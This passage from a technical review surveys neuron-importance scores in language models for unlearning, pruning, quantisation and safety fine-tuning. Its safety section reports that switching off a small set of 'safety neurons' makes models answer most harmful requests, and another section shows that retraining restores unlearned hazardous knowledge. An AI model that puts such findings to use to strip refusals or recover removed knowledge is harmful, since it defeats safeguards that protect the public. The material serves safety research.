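The method nevertheless worked fairly well when it deleted few neurons. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting 2% of the neurons reduced accuracy on the unwanted profiles from 49.2% to 38.4%, and on the profiles to keep from 46.7% to 44.9%. Deleting 10% reduced these to 34.8% and 34.2%. The larger cut therefore lowered accuracy on the unwanted profiles by less than 4 more points, but on the profiles to keep by almost 11. The trade-off was milder in a second model, Idefics2-8B. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover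 the deleted facts.

### Neurons or single weights?

A neuron may be too large a unit to delete. Suppose one neuron responds to brackets in both Python and algebra, using partly different input weights for each. Deleting the neuron harms both skills, whereas deleting only some of its weights might harm just one.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, compared deleting neurons with deleting single weights to remove Python from a model with 14 million parameters. They deleted neurons that were active on Python and inactive on Wikipedia text. To choose weights, they scored each one by multiplying the activation that enters it by the activation that comes out. They call deleting weights "dramatically better" and conclude that neurons are not fine-grained enough. That conclusion may not hold for larger models, in which each neuron probably serves fewer purposes.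 Methods that used gradients to choose the changes did better than either.

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had good results deleting individual weights in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of its input and selected the top-scoring weights for maths. They then excluded any that also scored high on general language tasks and set the rest to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting this final selection, 1.5% to 1.8% of all parameters, removed nearly all of the model's ability in maths. It harmed performance on other tasks about as much as deleting the same number of random weights did. Without the step that spared generally useful weights, the deletion ruined performance on the other tasks too.

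The damage also extended to three maths tests that weren't used to choose the weights, which suggests the method found more than the quirks of one dataset. Christ and colleagues compared the method with LAPE, which selects whole neurons by how often they are active on different tasks. LAPE's results varied widely between models. We can't tell from this comparison whether selecting weights works better than selecting neurons, because the two methods also use different scores.

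Removing whole neurons is more practical than zeroing individual weights when the aim is a smaller model. Siam and colleagues could delete the neurons from the weight matrices, and a 35% cut reduced the 7B model's memory use from 14.3 to 10.6 gigabytes. Zeros scattered through a matrix normally save nothing unless the software and hardware can exploit them.

### Does a deleted skill come back?

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that deletion is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not retrain their models to check, because of the cost. Part of the hypothesis follows from how training works. If all of a neuron's input and output weights are zero, its activation is zero, so its output weights get no training signal. Its input weights get none either, because their signal passes through the output weights. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore cannot restore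 the neuron, but the remaining neurons can still learn the skill.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found that small models trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text could regain a deleted skill when retrained. They ranked units by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, then deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining with two passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915.

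The concept had partly moved to earlier layers, often to units that already responded to something similar. One unit that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a unit's old and new roles is imprecise.

Two details weaken the case that the ability survived in hidden form. The models originally learned the task in three passes, so two more passes are nearly enough to learn it from scratch. In DistilGPT2, a compact GPT-2, deleting the top half of the ranking lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. In that model, the ranking evidently did not identify the units most important to the task.

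Siam and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored 16 points to the 7B maths model after the 35% cut and reduced endless repetition from 99.55% of answers to 18.12%. But they did not give the intact models the same fine-tuning, so some of the gain may be ordinary learning. They also fine-tuned only models that had lost their least specific neurons. Fine-tuning a model that had lost the top tenth of its neurons would test more directly whether a deleted skill returns.

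Sondej and colleagues retrained the model after unlearning in every test, and compared the result with a model that had been retrained without any unlearning. Almost all the many methods they tried made the model bad at the unwanted task, but retraining typically restored the ability at once. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an account of the same project, offers a reason. Making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that Rome is the capital of Italy. The unlearning had apparently disrupted something the two facts share, such as the handling of the word "capital", and retraining on other facts could repair that.

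Their own method, MUDMAN, therefore changes a weight only if the change both harms the unwanted ability and helps the wanted ones. It repeatedly retrains a copy of the model on the unwanted ability, so that any part that was only suppressed becomes active again and can be removed. MUDMAN beat the previous best method by 40%, though the researchers tested it on models of at most about a billion parameters.

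Newer tests on larger models also show rapid recovery, although they removed knowledge by training, not by deleting neurons. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%, and 25 steps of fine-tuning on 100 examples brought it back to 61.0%.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this fragility to the directions in which a model's internal states vary most. Existing methods mainly change these directions, which retraining easily restores, while changes to directions that vary less last longer. Ranking neurons by mean absolute activation may have the same weakness because it favours neurons with large activations, but this would need a separate test.

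## Can the scores choose what to keep, protect or retrain?

Importance scores work better for shrinking a model than for removing a skill from it. Activation size is most useful for deciding which weights to store at high precision, because there is an arithmetic reason to expect it to work there. For retraining, the choice of neurons may matter less than the headline results suggest, since training random neurons from the same layers worked almost as well in the one study here that tried it. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

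### Shrinking a model for a task

To make a model smaller or faster, researchers delete the neurons that score lowest. In *SEAP*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to score neurons separately for each task. They computed the scores on training questions from common-sense, science and reading benchmarks, with the correct answers included. One of their scores multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared length of its weight vector. They built a mask (a list of the parts to keep) for each task, and a general mask from the scores averaged over all tasks. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for these masks and for FLAP, an earlier method that computes the same score on general text.

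| Model and share removed | Intact | FLAP | General mask | Mask for each task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, 20% | 66.97 | 62.07 | 64.75 | 65.46 |
| Llama 2 7B, 50% | 66.97 | 46.82 | 54.71 | 55.73 |
| Llama 2 13B, 20% | 69.46 | 66.76 | 68.75 | 68.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, 50% | 69.46 | 51.78 | 60.89 | 60.24 |

Liang and colleagues report that SEAP beats earlier methods by over 20% in relative terms at the larger cut, which is a gap of 9 to 10 percentage points on the 7B model. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from calibrating on questions like those in the test. Using a separate mask for each task adds at most about a point on the 7B model and does slightly worse than the general mask on the 13B model.

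Guessing would score about 36% on these benchmarks, so the 7B model loses more than a third of its accuracy above chance after a 50% cut, but the model with the general mask generates text 1.48 times as fast.

Liang and colleagues also found that early layers are more easily damaged than later ones, so they cut less from the early layers than from any others except the last few, which they left whole. Yao and Gultepe's rule may do the opposite, because it cuts most from the layers with the lowest activations, and activation tends to grow with depth.

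Yao and Gultepe's results don't show which rule is better, because pruning accounted for little of the compression. Storing the weights of Llama 2 7B in 8 bits reduced its size from 26.95 to 7.21 gigabytes, and pruning neurons and compressing the attention matrices reduced it only slightly further, to 6.86. The final model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from the original's 5.47 to 4.91, probably because the method ends with 200 steps of fine-tuning. On a broader collection of web text, perplexity worsened from 6.85 to 7.11.

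### Scoring again while the model writes

A multiple-choice benchmark needs only a short answer, but a reasoning model writes out long working, and one bad stretch can ruin the result. Kim and colleagues studied which neurons reasoning models use as they write. In two models, 72% to 76% of the important neurons became strongly active at least twice during an answer, typically 21 to 23 tokens apart, so a neuron that is weakly active at one point may be needed again soon.

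Their method therefore updates its selection every 20 tokens and keeps earlier scores. Without the earlier scores, average accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3% in the Qwen model and from 34.5% to 25.5% in the Llama model.

They also addressed a problem with serving many users. A server usually processes several prompts at once, and the prompts have to share one mask. TEAL, an earlier method, skips activations below a threshold chosen using single texts. Combining several prompts changes the distribution of activations, so the threshold no longer removes the intended share. The table gives average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks with four prompts at a time and a 50% removal target.

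| Model | Intact | Scored every 20 tokens | Scored once, on the prompt | TEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.7 | 54.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71.3 | 34.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Under TEAL, at least 96% of answers to a set of competition maths problems got stuck in endless repetition, compared with under 4% for the new method on these two models. But TEAL was the better choice for a single prompt and for targets below about 40%.

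Even the best method lost 19 to 37 points here, but at the same target it stayed within about 1% of the intact model on tasks that need no long reasoning. Accuracy figures for pruned models are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of task. The target percentages also aren't comparable between papers. Kim and colleagues leave the attention layers alone and regularly run the whole model to collect new scores, so they skip less than half of the model overall.

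### The language of the calibration text

Most pruning studies calibrate on English, although many people use language models in other languages. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (*Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, 2024) removed half of the individual weights from multilingual models and varied the language of the calibration text. They used two standard methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which both select the weights to remove partly by the model's activations on that text.

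The calibration language made a large difference to how well the pruned model predicted Arabic text, but little difference for English. When Llama 3 8B was pruned with SparseGPT, its perplexity on Arabic was 17.2 after calibration on Arabic and 34.4 after calibration on English. Its perplexity on English was 13.0 after calibration on English and 14.0 after calibration on Arabic.

Results on actual tasks were less consistent. Kurz and colleagues made 50 comparisons, each for one model, pruning method, task and language. Calibrating in the task's language gave the best accuracy in only 26 of them, 18 with SparseGPT and 8 with Wanda. The calibration language could still make a large difference. On an English reading test, Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT scored 71.4% when calibrated on English and 50.0% when calibrated on Chinese.

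No calibration language preserved the model's factual knowledge. On factual questions in English, Llama 3 8B scored 38.3 before pruning and between 18.0 and 20.3 afterwards, with every calibration language Kurz and colleagues tried. In German, the score fell from 26.8 to between 4.8 and 10.5. They suggest that pruning keeps the strong features of a language and loses subtler ones that support knowledge and reasoning in every language. It also tends to remove language-specific neurons that are rarely active. A pruned model may therefore still predict text well after losing much of its factual knowledge.

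### Protecting weights from rounding

Mean absolute activation has its clearest justification in quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. With 3 bits, a weight can take only eight values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, wrote down how much this changes a layer's output. For one weight with input x:

error = Δ × r × x

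Δ is the step between neighbouring values, and r is the rounding error as a fraction of a step, which lies between 0 and 0.5 and averages about 0.25. If N is the number of bits, the step is:

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

The 128 weights in each group share the same Δ, so the size of any one weight has little effect on its rounding error unless it is the largest in its group. The input multiplies this error in the output. Suppose Δ is 0.04 and r is 0.25, so a weight is off by 0.01. An input of 0.1 makes the output error 0.001, while an input of 10 makes it 0.1.

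AWQ therefore scores each channel, meaning all the weights that multiply the same input, by the mean absolute value of that input. In the matrix that holds the output weight vectors, the inputs are the neurons' activations, so each channel is one neuron's output weight vector and its score is that neuron's mean absolute activation. In other matrices, the inputs are attention units or entries of the running state.

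Lin and colleagues tested the idea by rounding models' weights to 3 bits while keeping 1% of the channels in 16 bits. They chose these channels by activation, by weight size or at random, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | All in 16 bits | All rounded | 1% kept by activation | 1% kept by weight size | 1% kept at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
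| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Choosing by activation repaired almost all of the damage in the two larger models. Choosing by weight size did about as badly as choosing at random, as expected from the formula. Few other uses of activation rankings beat a random control so clearly.

Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s before rounding and dividing their inputs by s. Without rounding, this would leave the output unchanged. If the largest weight in a group stays the same, so does the rounding step Δ, and the error from the scaled weights shrinks by a factor of s. In OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in the top 1% of channels reduced perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by four reduced it only to 12.36,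 because this enlarged Δ in about a fifth of the groups and increased the error of the other weights there.

The final method gives every channel its own factor:

s = (average absolute input)^α

A quick search finds the α between 0 and 1 that changes each layer's output least. At α = 0 nothing is scaled up, and at α = 1 the scaling factor grows in proportion to the input. This brought the perplexity of OPT-6.7B to 11.39, the same as when 1% of the channels are kept in 16 bits.

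AWQ has stayed in use. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) used it to examine how compression affects the code that models write, and *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) used it to fit a model onto a small board with little memory bandwidth.

The score suits this job because it only has to predict the size of a small arithmetic error. Deletion is harder because the length of the neuron's output weight vector also matters. A large error can also be harmless if later layers ignore its direction, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't make the ranking much less useful in practice.

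### Retraining only the safety neurons

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If a small group of neurons produces the refusals, training only those neurons might make the model safer without affecting its other abilities.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched for a group of safety neurons. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. They score each neuron by how much the layer's output changes when they set that row or column to zero. For a feed-forward neuron, this equals the absolute activation times the length of the output weight vector. They call a neuron a safety neuron if its score exceeds a threshold on every harmful request in a sample.

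In a check on Llama 2 7B Chat, switching off about 0.5% of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4.2% to 87.2%. Switching off an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the model's average score on general knowledge and maths only from 36.5 to 34.8, so they do seem to be fairly specific to safety.

Zhao and colleagues' training method, SN-Tune, updates only the safety neurons, in a single pass through 50 examples of refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5% to 2.0%, while the general ability score rose slightly, from 67.4 to 68.4. But training a small group of neurons doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model will keep working. When they trained the base version of Llama 2 7B for ten passes instead of one, both its harmful answers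 and its general ability fell to zero.

They compared SN-Tune with another safety method but not with training random neurons, so their results don't show how much the selection contributed. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, did compare their method with training random neurons. They tested models that take both images and text on harmful requests in ten languages. To score each feed-forward neuron, they averaged its signed activation over the harmful requests, so positive and negative values can cancel, and multiplied the result by the length of its output weight vector. Then they took the top 3% of neurons in each layer and dropped those that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless inputs.

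The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B. The random neurons matched the chosen ones in number and came from the same layers. Ordinary LoRA does not select neurons.

| Change to the model | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.71 | 19.57 |
| Random neurons switched off | 26.11 | 20.74 |
| Chosen neurons switched off | 51.23 | 58.44 |
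| Random neurons trained | 7.66 | 7.34 |
| Chosen neurons trained | 6.19 | 5.47 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 7.22 | 6.88 |

Switching off the chosen neurons has a much larger effect than switching off random ones, but the gap is small when the neurons are trained instead. Training random neurons delivered 94% of the improvement on image-based harm and 87% on text-based harm. These figures don't support Shi and colleagues' description of the chosen neurons as "irreplaceable" targets for training. A likely explanation is that the model's existing refusals depend on particular neurons, but many others in the same layers can learn to produce refusals too.

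Selecting neurons might still help to preserve other abilities. On a test of image understanding, ordinary LoRA reduced the score of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, from 47.1 to 30.0, while training only the chosen neurons raised it to 51.0. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods differed by less than a point. For random neurons, Shi and colleagues report only safety results, so the benefit in LLaVA could come from training fewer parameters (0.03% of the model instead of 0.11%) rather than from the choice of neurons.

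### Protecting refusals during later training

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happens because some safety neurons are also used for general tasks. To find the neurons used for general tasks, they ran their scoring method on Wikipedia text and called the resulting set "foundation neurons". A variant of their method, RSN-Tune, strengthens only the safety neurons outside this set, before the model is fine-tuned for another purpose.

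They then fine-tuned two models on school maths problems and measured the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

| Model | Before maths training | After it, no protection | After it, SN-Tune first | After it, RSN-Tune first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 41 | 38 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36 | 79 | 72 | 41 |

RSN-Tune hardly affected what the models learned, as their maths scores were within 0.3 points of the scores without protection. It also trains fewer neurons than SN-Tune, so its advantage can't come from doing more safety training. This is decent evidence that the choice of neurons matters for protection, although a comparison with a random set of the same size would have been a better test. The protection is only partial, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a shortage of safety neurons that aren't also used for general tasks.

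Freezing the safety neurons during the maths training would protect them more directly. But freezing any part of a model limits how far training can change it, so freezing random neurons should also reduce forgetting somewhat. To show that the scores help, a researcher would need to repeat the training with an equal number of random neurons frozen in each layer and compare how much the model forgets in each case.

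### Are the safety neurons in attention or feed-forward layers?

Zhao and colleagues found 77% of the safety neurons of Llama 2 7B Chat in its attention layers. Switching off those in the first 10 layers was almost enough to stop the model from refusing. Shi and colleagues found theirs in feed-forward layers, mostly between layers 20 and 30.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, also studied feed-forward neurons, but compared a model before and after safety training. They ran both versions on the same text and scored each neuron by the root mean square of the difference between its two activations. A very active neuron therefore ranks low if safety training left its activation unchanged.

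To test the ranking, they generated text with the less safe version while replacing the activations of its top 20,000 neurons, at every token, with those from the safer version. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect on safety. The published version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, reports that about 5% of the neurons restore over 90% of the safety performance.

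The recovery looks somewhat smaller when measured as a share of the gap between the two versions. Based on Chen and colleagues' scores, the recovery on the main test was complete for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it was between 71% and 82%. The procedure also needs activations from the safer model, so it can help researchers study safety training but can't replace it. The neurons important for safety overlapped heavily with those important for helpfulness, and the two aims required different activations from the shared neurons. Retraining those neurons to make a model refuse harmful requests could therefore make it less helpful.

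These studies disagree less than they seem to. Chen et al. and Shi et al. searched only feed-forward layers, so they could not have found safety neurons in attention. Chen et al. also changed only the feed-forward layers during safety training, so the important differences were likely to show up there.

The figure of 77% depends partly on the scales of two different measures. For feed-forward neurons, Zhao and colleagues measure the change in the layer's output. For attention, they use a faster approximation that measures the change in how strongly tokens attend to one another. The two quantities have no common unit, so the same threshold, such as 0.1, could be strict for one and lenient for the other. Multiplying either measure by ten would change the share of safety neurons in attention, even though the model stayed the same.

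Both kinds of layer could also be involved at different stages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models understand a request mainly through attention, and later feed-forward neurons might then help to produce the refusal. Researchers could test this by scoring both kinds of unit on the same outcome, such as how much the probability of a refusal drops when they switch the unit off. The answer may make little practical difference for retraining. SN-Tune trains both kinds of unit, Shi and colleagues train only feed-forward neurons, and both methods made models refuse far more harmful requests.

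## Why can a very active neuron matter little, and a quiet one a lot?

Zhao and colleagues' two measures had no common unit, and a similar problem affects neurons within a single layer. A neuron changes the running state by its activation times its output weight vector, but mean absolute activation measures only the activation. The average also leaves out how the activation varies from token to token and what later layers do with the result. Any of these omissions can misrank a neuron, and correcting for one usually leaves the others.

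### Two identical networks with different rankings

Let g and u be a gated neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up, and v its output vector. The neuron adds s(g · x) × (u · x) × v to the running state. Now multiply u by 10 and divide v by 10:

s(g · x) × (10u · x) × (v / 10) = s(g · x) × (u · x) × v

The neuron's contribution is the same for every input, so the network computes exactly the same function, but the neuron's mean absolute activation is ten times as high. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) works through this rescaling for single SwiGLU neurons, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) covers gated layers in general, with any nonzero factor. The sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe is the case where the factor is −1.

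*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the rescaling doesn't work on g, because s is not proportional to its input. In SwiGLU, s(1) is 0.73 but s(10) is almost 10. The rescaling is also exact in a ReLU layer, which has no gate, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. According to Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, it fails in a plain GELU layer. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and 10 into 10, but an exact rescaling would need 8.4. Plain GELU neurons still have output vectors of different lengths, and the score doesn't account for those lengths either.

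Relative scores avoid the problem if ε is zero. Scaling a neuron's activations by 10 changes its forget score F and retain score R to 10F and 10R, so their ratio is still F / R. In the standardised difference, the two means and the standard deviation all grow tenfold, so the factor cancels. A positive ε brings the problem back. With ε at 0.01, a neuron with a forget score of 0.002 and a retain score of 0.0001 has a ratio of 0.198. Rescaling the neuron by 100 raises its ratio to 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 10, although the model's outputs stay the same.

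*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how much rescaling can change a ranking. Asiaee selected the half of an image classifier's units with the highest variance, rescaled every unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 without changing the network's output, and selected again. The overlap (units in both selections divided by units in either) was 0.346, about the same as for two random halves. When Asiaee instead ranked units by variance times the squared length of their output weights, the selections before and after rescaling were identical.

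These factors are artificial, and trained networks may be much less uneven. In an unaltered classifier, accuracy after removing half of the units was 53.4% when the corrected score was used to choose them and 52.6% when plain variance was used. The correction adds almost no computation, but a difference this small gives little reason to expect a large gain from it.

A related method prunes individual weights independently of scale. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) scores each weight by multiplying the absolute weights along every path that contains it, then adding up the products. A path with weights 2 and 3 gives 6, and so does the rescaled version with weights 20 and 0.3. On an image classifier, the method matched ordinary pruning by weight size when removing 10% to 80% of the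 weights. After a random rescaling, it still removed the same weights, while pruning by size removed different ones and accuracy dropped sharply. But the method covers only ReLU networks without attention, and it uses no data, so it can't distinguish one skill from another.

A simple correction is to multiply a neuron's mean absolute activation by the length of its output vector. The product is the average size of the neuron's contribution, and it stays the same if the activation is scaled up and the output vector is scaled down by the same factor. The product doesn't measure whether the contribution affects the answer.

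Scale does affect retraining. If one set of weights is multiplied by 10 and its partner divided by 10, a step of plain gradient descent changes the enlarged weights 100 times less, relative to their size, and the shrunken ones 100 times more. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 124 million parameters. The loss hardly changed at first, but after further training the model's perplexity was 3.78 higher than an unaltered copy's. Two neurons with identical effects can therefore respond very differently to fine-tuning.

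### Neurons that never change

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every token. It adds the same vector every time, so it works as a fixed bias and carries no information about the text. Its mean absolute activation of 5 could still put it at the top of the ranking.

Whether ablation makes this neuron look important depends on the replacement value. If a constant c replaces a neuron's activation, the average squared change in the layer's output is:

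(variance + (mean − c)²) × (length of v)²

The table applies this to three invented neurons with output vectors of length 1.

| Activation | Mean absolute activation | Change with zero | Change with the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 on every token | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 on half the tokens, 0 on the rest | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 on one token in 1,000, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Asiaee shows that deleting the constant neuron has no effect if an engineer adds 5v to the layer's bias. Models without a bias, such as Galactica according to Pochinkov and Schoots, would need one added.

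The simple correction is to choose a score that fits the method of deletion. Variance, which is zero for the constant neuron, is the right score when activations will be replaced with their means. Setting activations to zero requires a score based on distance from zero, such as the mean absolute activation or the root mean square.

Variance can also miss important neurons when a researcher measures it on only one dataset. A neuron that outputs 5 on every token of code and 0 on every token of prose has no variance on code, yet it separates the two perfectly. The researcher would have to compare its activations on code with those on a second dataset, such as prose, to find it.

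### Neurons that are rarely active

The third neuron in the table might respond to the name of a rare disease. Its score of 0.01 is lower than the score of a neuron that activates at 0.02 on every token, but it may determine the answer when the name occurs. Deleting it would barely affect perplexity on general text, because it is inactive on 999 of every 1,000 tokens.

A small sample can miss such a neuron. If its active tokens occur independently, there is a 76% chance that none of them appears among the 268 positions Aguilar used. Eswar and colleagues used 128 passages with up to 16,384 tokens in total, enough for about 16 occurrences.

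Using the root mean square helps, because it gives this neuron a score of 0.32 and the steadier one 0.02. Averaging only over the tokens on which a neuron is active would give this one a score of 10. A third option is to use calibration data in which the relevant tokens are common, such as medical text. But all three corrections also raise the scores of neurons that are active on a rare token and make no difference there, because activation statistics don't measure a neuron's effect on the answer.

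### High ratios from almost silent neurons

In the earlier four-neuron example, neuron C ranked first by ratio with a forget score of only 0.002, while neuron B had a forget score of 0.9. If both neurons' output vectors have length 1, deleting C moves the running state by an average of 0.002 per token, and deleting B moves it 450 times as far.

Chance makes this worse for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000 in both datasets, and we sample 1,000 tokens from each, there is about a 23% chance that the forget sample contains a token that activates it and the retain sample contains none. With ε at zero, the neuron's ratio is then infinite, although it is active equally often in both datasets. A model with 300,000 neurons could have many such neurons at the top of its ranking.

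A larger ε pushes these neurons down, and so does requiring a minimum forget score. Both remedies depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale, so it makes sense to multiply by the length of the output vector first:

ratio = (F × length of v) / (R × length of v + ε)

Rescaling a neuron no longer changes its ratio, even with a positive ε. But the researcher still has to choose ε, and one value won't suit every layer.

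### Contributions that cancel, oppose the answer or have no effect

Two neurons in the same layer might add 10v and −10v on the same tokens, where v is a vector. Both rank high, and deleting either one changes the running state a lot, but deleting both changes nothing because their contributions cancel. The reverse can happen when two neurons back each other up, so that the model keeps working if either one is deleted but fails if both are.

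Scores that treat neurons one at a time don't account for interactions between them. Asiaee examined how changes to a small image classifier's units affect its loss, and found that interactions between units made up a large part of the effect. Recomputing one of his scores after each removal, instead of scoring once, slightly raised the reduced network's agreement with the original, from 0.584 to 0.614, in a test that swaps activations between inputs.

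A neuron can also work against the correct answer. Let w be the vector the model uses to score the correct next token. Leaving aside the normalisation before the final comparison, the neuron's direct effect on the logarithm of that token's odds is roughly:

direct effect = h × (v · w)

If h is 4 and v · w is −0.5, the effect is −2, so deleting the neuron makes the odds of the correct token about seven times as high. If v is at right angles to w, the direct effect is zero however active the neuron is.

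In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) give similar reasons for distrusting activation size in models that process images and text. They note that a highly active neuron may be polysemantic (it responds to several unrelated things) or inhibitory, or that later attention layers may filter out what it adds. In one test, they switched off the 1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that ranked highest by a statistic based on how often each neuron is active. The model's score on questions about images rose by 2.4% in relative terms, suggesting that some of those neurons had been hurting its performance.

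The direct-effect formula is a simple correction to ranking by mean absolute activation, because it accounts for sign and direction and gives the same result when a neuron is rescaled. For an answer of several tokens, Wang and colleagues average the tokens' vectors. But the formula misses all indirect effects. A neuron in an early layer may have no direct influence on the answer and still supply something that a later layer uses. Gradient-based scores can include such effects.

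### Neurons that rank high for every task

Relative scores rank neurons lower if they are active on nearly any text. The rule that Shi and colleagues used to exclude general-purpose neurons has a similar effect, but it uses a hard cutoff, so a neuron just outside the top 3% for harmless inputs stays on the list.

These corrections find neurons that are specific to a task, but the task may depend more on other neurons. When Wang and colleagues switched off groups of neurons, the neurons important for two tasks usually mattered more to each task than the neurons important for that task alone. Leaving out general-purpose neurons when protecting a skill could therefore leave the neurons it most depends on unprotected.

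### Extreme activations on a few tokens

Some numbers inside a language model are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied these in the running state, where they are entries rather than neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short text were this large. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. These large numbers always appeared in the same two entries, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

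Sun and colleagues then changed these four numbers at the layer where they first appear:

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The massive activations work like the neuron that always outputs 5, but on a far larger scale. The model depends on them, although their values hardly vary with the text.

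Feed-forward neurons produce these values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones. The values stay in the running state until one or a few late blocks add nearly equal values with the opposite sign. The large early and late contributions cancel, but the layers in between depend on the early ones.

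In some models, a single neuron produces most of the massive values. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one entry in the input to the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B triggers them. In one example, this entry was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the others. When the entry is large, one of the layer's 8,192 neurons dominates the output. They also fed the layer random inputs and moved the largest number into different positions. Massive values appeared when it was in that entry, but not when it was in the others they tried.

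Extreme activations also occur in the neurons themselves. In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) found them in the early and late layers of models with gated neurons, on a few tokens such as the start marker, a line break or an apostrophe. The largest usually came at the token's first occurrence. Models without gated neurons had much smaller peaks.

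A few tokens with very large activations can dominate an average. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1,000 on the first token of each text and 0.1 on every other token. Its mean absolute activation is 20.1 on texts of 50 tokens and 2.1 on texts of 500 tokens. If the forget set consists of short texts and the retain set of long ones, its mean is about 9.6 times higher on the forget set, although the neuron behaves identically on both. A researcher might then mistake it for a neuron specialized to the forget set, delete it and break the model. This is one way the "critical neurons" suspected by Pochinkov and Schoots could end up among the deleted ones.

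Using texts of equal length removes that error. A researcher can also leave the first token and the first few punctuation marks out of the average, or use the median, which is 0.1 for this neuron on texts of any length. Yang and colleagues looked for the layers that need such care by taking the largest activation on each token and dividing the highest of these values by their median. When they stored the activations less precisely in the four parts of Mistral 7B with the highest ratios, perplexity rose from 8.35 to 69.45. Doing the same in four parts with middling ratios had no measurable effect.

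But if a researcher leaves out the extreme tokens, the neuron's score falls to 0.1, and a method that deletes the lowest-ranked neurons may remove it even though the model can't work without it. The researcher would need to keep a separate list of such neurons to leave alone.

Activation size is a poor guide to which neurons to modify. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the most active channel in the inputs to attention layers made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly whatever the prompt, but only slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems.

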